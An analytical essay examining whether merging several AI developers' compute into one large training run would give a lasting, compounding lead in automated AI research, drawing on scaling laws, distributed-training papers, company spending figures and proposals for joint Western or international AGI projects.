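# Whether pooling compute for the largest training run gives a compounding lead in automated AI research

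## The argument for one large training run

Pooling compute means combining the computing hardware of several AI developers in one project, which can then train a larger model than any of them could train alone. The idea has become more significant as AI systems have taken over parts of AI research. If a larger model is also a better researcher, and a better researcher builds a better successor, then a project that takes the lead by outspending the others may keep it. This conclusion depends on several claims about how training works, who can pay for it, and how better or more numerous researchers affect the progress of research, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

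### Compute and the automated researcher

A training run produces an AI model. The developer starts with a large network of adjustable numbers, feeds it data, and has a computer repeatedly correct the numbers to improve the network's outputs. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known in the field as compute. The same word is used for the chips that perform them. A frontier training run uses about as much compute as any project has yet used on a single model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such runs can take three months or more. The paper's authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as academics.

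Developers use compute for more than the final training run. Experiment compute is used to test new network designs or data mixtures, usually on smaller models, before they are used in the final run. Inference compute runs trained models for customers or the developer's own staff. R&D compute covers final runs, experiments and inference used for research, but not inference for customers. Outsiders know little about how developers divide it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to four companies over eleven years, and call the result their coarsest variable.

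An automated researcher is a copy of an AI model doing research tasks that human staff would otherwise do. Given a goal, it writes code, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of a narrow version of this loop, in which one of its Claude models speeds up code that trains a small model as much as it can while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human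 researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

According to Anthropic, humans still supply most of the research taste: they choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Models have improved somewhat here too. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the figures show improvement between models but not that Claude has better taste than its users.

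A project's research output depends on researcher quality, meaning the amount of useful research one copy produces, and on the number of copies. Whitfill and Wu write the number of copies as A × K / c, where A is the software level (an index of how good a project's algorithms are), K is the inference compute and c is the compute that one copy needs. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity at around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day and assume that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That gives about 20 million full-time researchers, though this could be off by perhaps a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than present ones, but a much larger model might need more.

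Two quantities describe how research turns into progress. Returns to research effort, written r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If AI systems do all the research, better software enlarges the research workforce, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last if r is above one, and later if r is below one. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide margins of error. The parallel-research exponent, λ, describes the effect of crowding, which occurs when many researchers work at once and some repeat each other's work or wait for results they need. At a λ of 0.5, four times the research only doubles the pace. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ cannot exceed one, but Chan and colleagues average a set of estimates and get 1.40, which would mean no crowding, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

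### Five premises

The case for pooling runs as follows.

1. The largest training run does not split without loss: four runs of a quarter the size are worth less than one run of the full size.
2. Only a pooled project can pay for a run that large.
3. The larger run yields a better automated researcher.
4. More copies of a smaller model do not make up the difference.
5. The better researcher builds a still better successor, and the advantage carries into later generations.

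If all five claims hold, the pooled project has a lead that compounds. But if several companies can each afford the largest useful run, merging them does not produce a better model, though it may have other benefits. A smaller project can also make up for lower quality by running more copies of its model if ten cheap copies do the work of one expensive copy, at least on tasks its model can do at all. And if the claim about later generations does not hold, the pooled project's lead stays fixed rather than compounding, though it may still matter a good deal.

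Most of these premises can hold to different degrees. The premise about splitting is true whether a split loses five per cent of the research or ninety, though those cases are very different. "Lead" is also ambiguous, because a constant lead in time can be a growing lead in capability. If progress is speeding up, a follower who stays exactly six months behind falls further and further behind in software level. An r above one does not settle whether a lead compounds, since it speeds up every fully automated project, including the follower's.

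### Where the argument comes from

The preference for big runs is older than automated research. On 12 June 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly" in an email whose recipients included Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. OpenAI (2024) published the email on 13 December 2024 in response to a filing in Musk's lawsuit against the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, gives the same author and date.

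Sutskever thought a cluster was far more valuable for running one big experiment quickly than for running many experiments side by side. For years nobody could spread a single experiment over many machines, so Google's hardware only let it run more experiments, and an academic lab could keep up. Then engineers learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to run one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could run in a similar time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

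The email is weak evidence for pooling. Sutskever gave no measurement to support the 95%, and in the same message he asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. The experiments he had in mind trained very small networks to play the video game Dota 2. He was also writing about experiments, of which a lab runs many, whereas the pooling argument concerns the one final run. His other emails from the period varied in how much weight they gave to compute. In February 2016 he had told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters matter less. In July 2017 he urged OpenAI to secure an overwhelming hardware advantage, but he reported in the same list that the company's bottleneck was the number of smart people trying out ideas. Automated researchers would relieve that shortage. Compute for testing ideas would then become scarcer relative to the ideas, but it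 does not follow that a lab should run one large test instead of many small ones.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson took up the merger itself in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), AGI being artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks. Their starting point was that combining all Western compute would, at first glance, speed up development. They then listed what might cancel the gain:

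- A central project would probably be more bureaucratic.
- Fewer projects might mean less innovation.
- China might centralise in response, and perhaps do it more efficiently.
- China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

Hadshar and Davidson left open whether the speed-up would outweigh all this. They also doubted that economies of scale lead all the way to a single project. If AGI brings in more than double what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs, and antitrust law also makes a single project less likely. They were very concerned that a leader could use automated research to pull decisively ahead, but thought that rules could prevent it, for instance by requiring the leader to sell its somewhat older models to competitors. They tentatively opposed centralisation because it would concentrate power,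 which is a separate matter from speed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is often quoted for the claim that a lead lasts. In an essay on chip exports to China, which Willison (2025) summarised on 29 January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In the fuller passage, which appears in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he called this "at least the possibility" and said it was unclear whether such a lead would last. Whitfill and Wu quote the sentence without the hedge.

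Amodei was writing about countries. The American lead he imagined came from having more total compute, because export controls would deny China millions of chips. Merging Western projects would put the same total compute under fewer organizations, and his essay gives no reason to think that this alone would create a durable lead. According to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post with extracts from the essay, he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. That would limit how many projects could compete, though not obviously to one. A commenter there objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, and the reply was that a thief would probably still lack the inference compute to compete. If so, a project whose models were stolen could still run more copies of them than the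 thief.

### How much of the research AI systems now do

AI developers report that automation of their work has advanced quickly. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure showing that the share of R&D work AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year, to August 2026. In a statement included in the same paper, OpenAI gives no percentage but reports AI assistance in practically all parts of its work, with agents that run code helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. However, OpenAI's own testing found that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

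All of this is self-reported, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it contributes to research progress. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Overall research has sped up much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) cites the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

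The gap between those two numbers matters for pooling. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that research needs compute as well as labour, so researchers must each become more than twice as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Estimates of how much more productive are guesses. The METR note puts the figure at around 3.5 times, and *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts it at about five. Anthropic's estimate was far higher, at roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, and Redwood Research is very sceptical of it. If Anthropic is nearer the truth, a better automated researcher adds rather little without more compute for experiments. That would weaken the claim that the quality of the researcher decides the contest, but a large stock of compute would be as valuable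 as ever.

### Four projects, separate or merged

In a simple example, four projects start from the same software level, with equally able staff. Each has one unit of training compute, one of experiment compute and one of inference compute to run its automated researchers. (A unit can be a different amount of compute for each of the three budgets.) If the projects stay separate, each trains its own model and keeps its findings to itself. If they merge, they can put all four training budgets into a single run. Each copy of the larger model may need more compute to run, and the last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that it needs twice as much.

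| | One separate project | Four separate projects together | Pooled project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single training run | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Experiment compute | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Inference compute | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Copies, at equal cost per copy | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Copies, if the larger model costs twice as much to run | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, the pooled project has twice as many researchers as any single project, but half as many as the four combined. Ignoring duplicated work, each of its copies must be worth at least two of the smaller ones for the pooled project to match the four projects' total output.

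The merger also pools experiments and researchers. Suppose the pooled project trained no larger model, but put its four units of experiments and researchers to work on one shared body of findings. With λ at 0.5, it would progress twice as fast as any one of the separate projects. Four independent companies could in principle get the same doubling by dividing up the research and sharing every result, so only the pooled project's gain beyond that doubling is due to the large run.

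If all four projects merge, none is left as a rival, so the pooled project's lead is over what the best of the four would have reached alone by the same date. It would lead an actual competitor only if there were a fifth project outside the merger, with one unit of each kind of compute.

The assumption that projects are equal favours the merger in one respect. Real teams with the same hardware progress at different speeds, because some are better at hiring, choosing research directions and fixing failed runs. Four separate projects are more likely than one merged project to include a team that is run very well. If the merged project's management is only average, that offsets part of the gain from the larger run.

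## Whether a run can be split, and who can pay for it

The case for merging the four equal projects holds only if one training run of four units is worth more than four runs of one unit each, and if none of the projects could pay for the larger run alone.

### What a quarter of the compute buys

Developers predict the outcome of a large run with a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a model called Chinchilla:

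L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E, fitted at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because language is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by using a finite network, with a = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the loss added by training on finite text, with b = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

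A run takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer gets the lowest loss from a given amount of compute by enlarging the network and the text together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Four times the compute therefore allows twice the parameters and twice the text. Doubling N cuts the second term by 21%, because 2^−0.34 is 0.79, and doubling D cuts the third by 18%. The pooled project's loss above the floor E is thus about a fifth lower than a separate project's. We cannot tell from the formula how much that reduction is worth in research.

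Four separate runs don't achieve this reduction, because N and D describe a single network, so each of the four models stops at the higher loss. If the projects train on much the same public text, they also use compute to learn much the same things four times.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports measured losses at small scale. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens, reached a loss of 2.460. A model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on 48 billion tokens with about 3.4 times the compute, reached 2.326. Using less than a third of the compute therefore raised the loss by 0.134, and a method for splitting a run is useful if it raises the loss by much less than that.

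A project with a quarter of the hardware could also train for four times as long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. A three-month pooled run would take one of the four projects a year if it used its hardware as intensively, which is over that limit. Frontier developers are already lengthening their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expected them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, so all developers have less and less room to train for longer.

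### Combining models that different teams trained

The simplest way to combine separate models is an ensemble. Every model reads the same text and scores each possible next token, and the system averages the scores to pick one. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues compared ensembles with single large models when text is scarce but compute is not. They trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens of web text, with strong penalties to keep the models from memorising it. As they enlarged a single model, its loss approached a limit of 3.43. As they added models of 300 million parameters each, the ensemble's loss approached 3.34. An ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, was enough to beat 3.43, while their largest single model had 1.4 billion parameters. This is probably because each member learns different features of the data, while a single model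 tends to settle on one.

This is good evidence that one large model is not always the best use of a large amount of compute. But the four projects have a fixed amount of compute, and as long as fresh text is available, a merged project can use its extra compute to train on more of it. Kim and colleagues did not test that case. They do note that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while developers' spending on pre-training compute grows fourfold, so frontier developers may end up short of fresh text, as in the experiment. The advantage of one large run over several smaller ones would then shrink, and might reverse.

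An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process every token. If four projects combined their models, they would have a better automated researcher, but it would use as much inference compute as four ordinary copies. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra compute by distillation (training one model on the outputs of others). A single model of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the benefit of an ensemble of eight. Whether they run the ensemble or distill it, the projects have to give each other access to their models, which competing companies normally refuse to do.

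Other methods build one network from parts that different teams trained. In Branch-Train-Merge, each team trains a copy of a common seed model on its own kind of text, and the final output is a weighted average of the copies' outputs. A later variant, BTX, puts the copies into a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. BTX needs a final round of training on everyone's combined data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this round. Each data owner receives the same public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert alongside it. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts can also work together when they are combined in one network.

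The merged model scored on average 41% higher than the public model on 31 tests, and about 10% higher than earlier merging methods. The comparison with joint training is more relevant to the pooling argument. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A jointly trained model with the same compute, which was enough for only half the data, averaged 46.3, and one with twice the compute averaged 51.5. So at equal compute, splitting the work slightly raised the average score.

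That result counts against the first premise, but only under conditions that the four projects do not meet. Every expert started from the same public model, so the teams had already shared a training run. Each expert also had its own field, such as code, mathematics or news, whereas four general-purpose developers would largely cover the same ground. Shi and colleagues report that experts trained without the frozen partner diverged too much to merge well. Models that companies trained separately from scratch, with different network designs, would be even harder to merge. Merging lets teams divide a joint project if they agree on a starting point, but it gives separate projects no way to catch up afterwards.

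### One model, several sites

A large run has to produce one set of parameters, but the chips do not all have to be in one place. In ordinary training they might as well be. Each group of chips works through part of the data, and after every step all the groups average their corrections before anybody continues. Over a slow connection between cities, the chips would spend much of their time waiting. A method called DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training, makes the exchanges rarer:

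1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains alone for a fixed number of steps, 30 in most of the tests by Charles and colleagues.
3. It works out how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
4. The system averages these movements over all sites and treats the average as one large correction to the shared model, carrying over some of the momentum of earlier corrections.
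5. Every site continues from the corrected model.

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes in this way, with up to eight copies training in parallel, and tuned the settings separately for each size. A selection of their final losses shows how much splitting hurts performance and how that changes with model size.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, one copy | DiLoCo, four copies | DiLoCo, eight copies |
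|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.332 | 2.351 |

Training the smallest model in four copies gave a loss 2.0% higher than ordinary training. For the largest model in the table, the gap was 0.3%, or 0.006, about a twentieth of the 0.134 difference between the two models trained with different amounts of compute. This comparison somewhat understates the harm from splitting the run, because DiLoCo's periodic large correction helps even with only one copy. Compared with one-copy DiLoCo, four copies raised the loss by 0.015, which is still small. In further runs at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two copies did better than ordinary training while reducing communication more than a hundredfold.

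In this version the sites still wait for each other at every exchange, so one broken machine can hold up all of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for sites to wait for each other. Each group of chips, which the Google team calls a learner, keeps training and sends pieces of its model to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser needs only a minimum number of learners to respond, though it waits briefly for slower ones if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and leaves a failed learner out of the average until it recovers.

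The team simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails once a year on average, so some chip in the cluster fails more than once a minute. Under ordinary training, the cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when training could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. With training split among eight learners, it spent 88%. At 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% and 80%. Model quality hardly changed. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with the split method under heavy simulated failures averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. The method also worked with a mix of two chip generations and let the team add spare chips partway through a run. Loosely connected training may therefore be the better choice for very large clusters, even inside one company.

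All of these runs were small. The one with 5 billion parameters used a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^22 operations. The largest run in Epoch AI's public records as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, more than ten thousand times as much. The trend with size is favourable, and both papers predict that it will continue, but nobody has published a comparison near the frontier. The million chips were simulated, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand.

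If the trend holds, the four projects could train one model together, each using its own data centres. They would still have to agree on a network design, a data mixture and who owns the result. Each site holds a complete copy of the model throughout training, so any participant could leave with it. Low-communication training therefore removes a practical obstacle to pooling, but it does not help projects that want to remain separate.

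### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

The scaling law describes pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages are called post-training, and much of their compute now goes to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The attempts don't depend on each other, so a thousand machines can each work on a different problem without communicating. To make an attempt, a site needs a recent copy of the model, and it only has to send back the text of the attempt and perhaps the score.

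Sending new parameters to a remote site takes far more data than sending back an attempt. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, whereas an attempt of 10,000 tokens comes to some tens of kilobytes. A developer can send new parameters less often, but the remote sites then work with an outdated copy, and their attempts are less useful for training the current model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes RL as inference-heavy and assumes that it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. This fits the view that RL consists largely of running the model, but it does not measure how well RL works across distant sites.

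RL has also become a larger part of training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers were increasing the post-training compute for these models tenfold every four months. Several sites can therefore share a growing part of a frontier run.

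But the attempts improve only the model that learns from them. If each of the four projects generates a million attempts and trains its own model, each model learns from a million, whereas a pooled project could train one model on all four million. RL makes it easier to spread one run over many places, but it doesn't change this difference.

### How much of a budget the final run takes

Whether only a pooled project can afford the largest run depends on what else a project has to pay for. In work published with Epoch AI, Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

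Denain and Wu then looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. For each released model, they estimated the number of operations in the final run and converted it into dollars using assumptions about chip prices and efficiency. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12%.

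These are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computing operations is probably higher. But each figure covers the final runs of all the models a company released in the period, and the largest single run was only part of that.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI seems hard to reconcile with the press report that Whitfill and Wu used, which said the company spent a third as much on research compute as on training. Epoch AI appears to have used the same figures, $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for the yearly write-down of research compute. If the final runs cost only about $500 million, most of the $3 billion must have gone to runs that did not produce a released model. The accounting category "training" would then be a poor guide to the size of the final run, and Whitfill and Wu's ratio would greatly understate the share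 spent on experiments.

More recent figures are less detailed. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its filing as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.93 billion of that, about two thirds, went to training, research and internal use, but Anthropic does not report final training runs separately. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the split of R&D spending between people, data, experiments and inference one of the biggest unknowns in the field, and ask companies to publish it.

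### Why GPT-5 was the smaller run

A developer with more money does not always train a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods, which made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Post-training was still so small that tripling it cost little. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

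Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, which would have given a better model than size or the new methods alone. RL on a large model needs a lot of testing, which is slow and expensive because the model is slow, and it needs problems and scoring programs that people first have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

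On this account, knowledge and time limited the size of the run more than money did. A merger would have helped somewhat, since a pooled project has more compute for experiments, but it would not have immediately produced the missing problems and scoring programs. Other companies' results also suggest that size was not decisive in those years. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more without clearly beating its rivals, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

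Epoch AI did not expect this to last. Once post-training is as large as pre-training, tripling it means tripling much of the run's cost, and developers have to enlarge the whole run again. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 now exists, but there is no public estimate of its training compute to test the prediction. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute by other means, and Stanford HAI finds that it has continued to rise, but there are no public estimates for the closed flagship models of 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year after its release, but this may be because information about its successors is missing.

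### Matching the merged run alone

Suppose each of the four projects has R&D compute of C a year and uses 10% of it for its final training run. Each run then uses 0.1C, while a merged project that kept the same proportions would use 0.4C. One of the four could match that by using 40% of its compute for the run, but this would leave it 0.6C for everything else, down from 0.9C. The merged project would have 3.6C left.

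At present shares, then, the second premise is false as it stands, because a single project has enough compute for the run that the merged project would make. But after that run, the merged project would have six times as much compute left for research. This ratio rises quickly as the final run takes a larger share s of the merged project's budget. To match the run, the single project has to spend a fraction 4s of its compute, which leaves it (1 − 4s)C, while the merged project keeps 4(1 − s)C.

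| Share of R&D compute in final runs | Each separate run | Merged run | Left to one project that matches it | Left to the merged project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05C | 0.2C | 0.8C | 3.8C |
| 10% | 0.1C | 0.4C | 0.6C | 3.6C |
| 20% | 0.2C | 0.8C | 0.2C | 3.2C |
| 25% | 0.25C | C | nothing | 3C |
| 30% | 0.3C | 1.2C | impossible | 2.8C |

At 20%, a project can still match the run, but it would have so little compute left for experiments that it would hardly know what to put in the run. The premise is true for a merger of four equal projects when the share is at least 25%, and for a merger of n equal projects when it is at least 1/n. MiniMax's share of 22.6% is just below the threshold for four, and the other two companies' shares are well below it.

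The merged project could also devote a larger share of its compute to the run. If it also used 40%, it would train with 1.6C, which no separate project could match whatever share it used. But it might not want to. Developers can already make their final runs larger by cutting experiments, and these three chose not to, which suggests that they valued the experiments more. A merged project with better-tested methods and more compute might judge differently. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share to final runs than leaders do, because followers can learn from others what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

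Matching the run also takes time. If C is the amount of computation a project's R&D chips can do in a year, a run of 0.4C would occupy all of them for almost five months, leaving none for experiments. Spread over nine months, the run would take a little over half of them. The merged project could finish the same run in three months with 40% of its chips. The separate project could therefore get an equally large model, but some months later, and under competition that delay may matter more than the money.

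A project can also escape the constraint by getting more compute from elsewhere, and companies are doing this fast. A factor of four is about one year's growth in Anthropic's compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget. The same page reports that SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a project can get more chips without taking over a rival.

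The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Merging four equal projects would quadruple the compute available for a single run, an increase that the trend would produce in a little over ten months. The merged project would stay ahead by that margin if all the projects kept growing equally fast. Ten months is a substantial lead in this field, but other projects could eventually afford a run of the same size.

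This could change if runs keep growing faster than the budgets of single companies. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If the compute used for the largest run grew fivefold a year from there and the price of computing did not fall, a run would cost $1 trillion in a little under five years. Falling prices would delay that somewhat. If final runs used a tenth of R&D compute, a developer would then need $10 trillion for R&D compute, far more than any company spends now. So either the growth of the largest runs slows well before that, or the final run's share of the budget rises substantially. If the share rises, developers would come closer to the point where they could pay for a run only by pooling.

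### Pooling only the run

The four projects could also pool compute for the training run and remain separate in everything else. If each put its 0.1C into a joint run, all of them would get the model trained with 0.4C, and each would keep 0.9C for its own research and products. None would gain a lead over the other three. They would have the same advantage in run size over an outside fifth project as a full merger would, but they would still divide their experiments among four organizations.

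Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's earlier analysis of a merged Western project, has proposed a similar arrangement. A central Pre-Training Project would do the pre-training and test the models for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the model to particular uses and sell access to it, and the central project would be barred from doing either. Only the central project would be allowed to increase the effective compute used in pre-training, so the companies could not race each other to train ever larger models. Davidson mainly wants to avoid the concentration of power that would come with a single seller of advanced AI. He thinks more work is needed to establish whether the limits on the central project would hold.

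The proposal would pool more than the run, because the central project would also do the post-training needed to turn the model into an AI research agent. It would have both the largest run and the best automated researchers, which it could use on its own next model. The companies would share the products of this loop but would not take part in it. The growth of post-training also makes it harder to separate the pooled work from the work left to the companies. If RL comes to take as much compute as pre-training, either the companies would repeat a large part of the training separately, or the central project would have to take over RL as well.

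William MacAskill's plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is much more ambitious. A coalition of democratic countries would fund AGI development and contract it out to one or more existing companies. The plan is based on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would also need two thirds of the founding members to agree. The project would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and members would ban frontier runs outside it. Under the draft treaty, which Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* reproduces, nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. That is about twice the estimated training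 compute of Grok 4.

MacAskill wants the larger runs so that the project can get far enough ahead to pause at a dangerous point without being overtaken. At fivefold growth a year, a run three times larger is about eight months ahead of the trend and one ten times larger is about 17 months ahead, so the pauses could not be very long unless the ban also held back everybody else. He also expects the opportunity for such a project to pass. He estimates that the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may find it hard to spend even that much on a single project, let alone ten times as much. They do have some means that companies lack, such as commissioning power plants and committing years ahead to buy large numbers of chips.

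The plan depends on training one model in several places, since half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States. Low-communication training would suit this well. But MacAskill would also encrypt the model and give each founding member only a part, if technically feasible, to keep any one country from taking it, whereas under DiLoCo each site trains a complete copy. The members would therefore need hardware that keeps the parameters secret even during training, or they would have to let only some countries host it. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that automated AI research will speed up progress only moderately.

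## How training compute turns into better research

Merging the four equal projects would quadruple the compute for a single run. This speeds up research only if the extra compute makes the model more capable in general and the more capable model then does more useful research. Researchers have measured the first step several times, though on older and smaller models than today's frontier models. Evidence for the second step comes from forecasting models that rely heavily on guesses and from a few recent tests of research judgement.

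### What four times the compute buys

METR measures capability by time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Horizons have grown exponentially, but training compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so the trend alone does not show how much each contributed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separated the two by comparing models within a family. The Llama 3.1 models share their algorithms and differ mainly in size and training compute, and so do the Qwen 2.5 models. With 30 data points from the two families, they fitted this relationship:

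horizon ∝ (A × C)^0.454

A is the software level and C is training compute. Quadrupling compute with unchanged algorithms multiplies the horizon by 4^0.454, or about 1.9. A model that could complete half of two-hour tasks would then complete half of tasks that take nearly four hours.

The formula fits the data well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. A curved version, in which extra compute helps less as models grow, fits slightly better. If the curved version is right, the merged project would gain less than a factor of 1.9. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and tested the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does.

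*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. Within three generations of Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so a fourfold increase in compute adds 0.23. That is about two fifths of the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and slightly more than the spread among the ten best models of late 2025, so a fourfold increase could move a company's model from tenth place to first.

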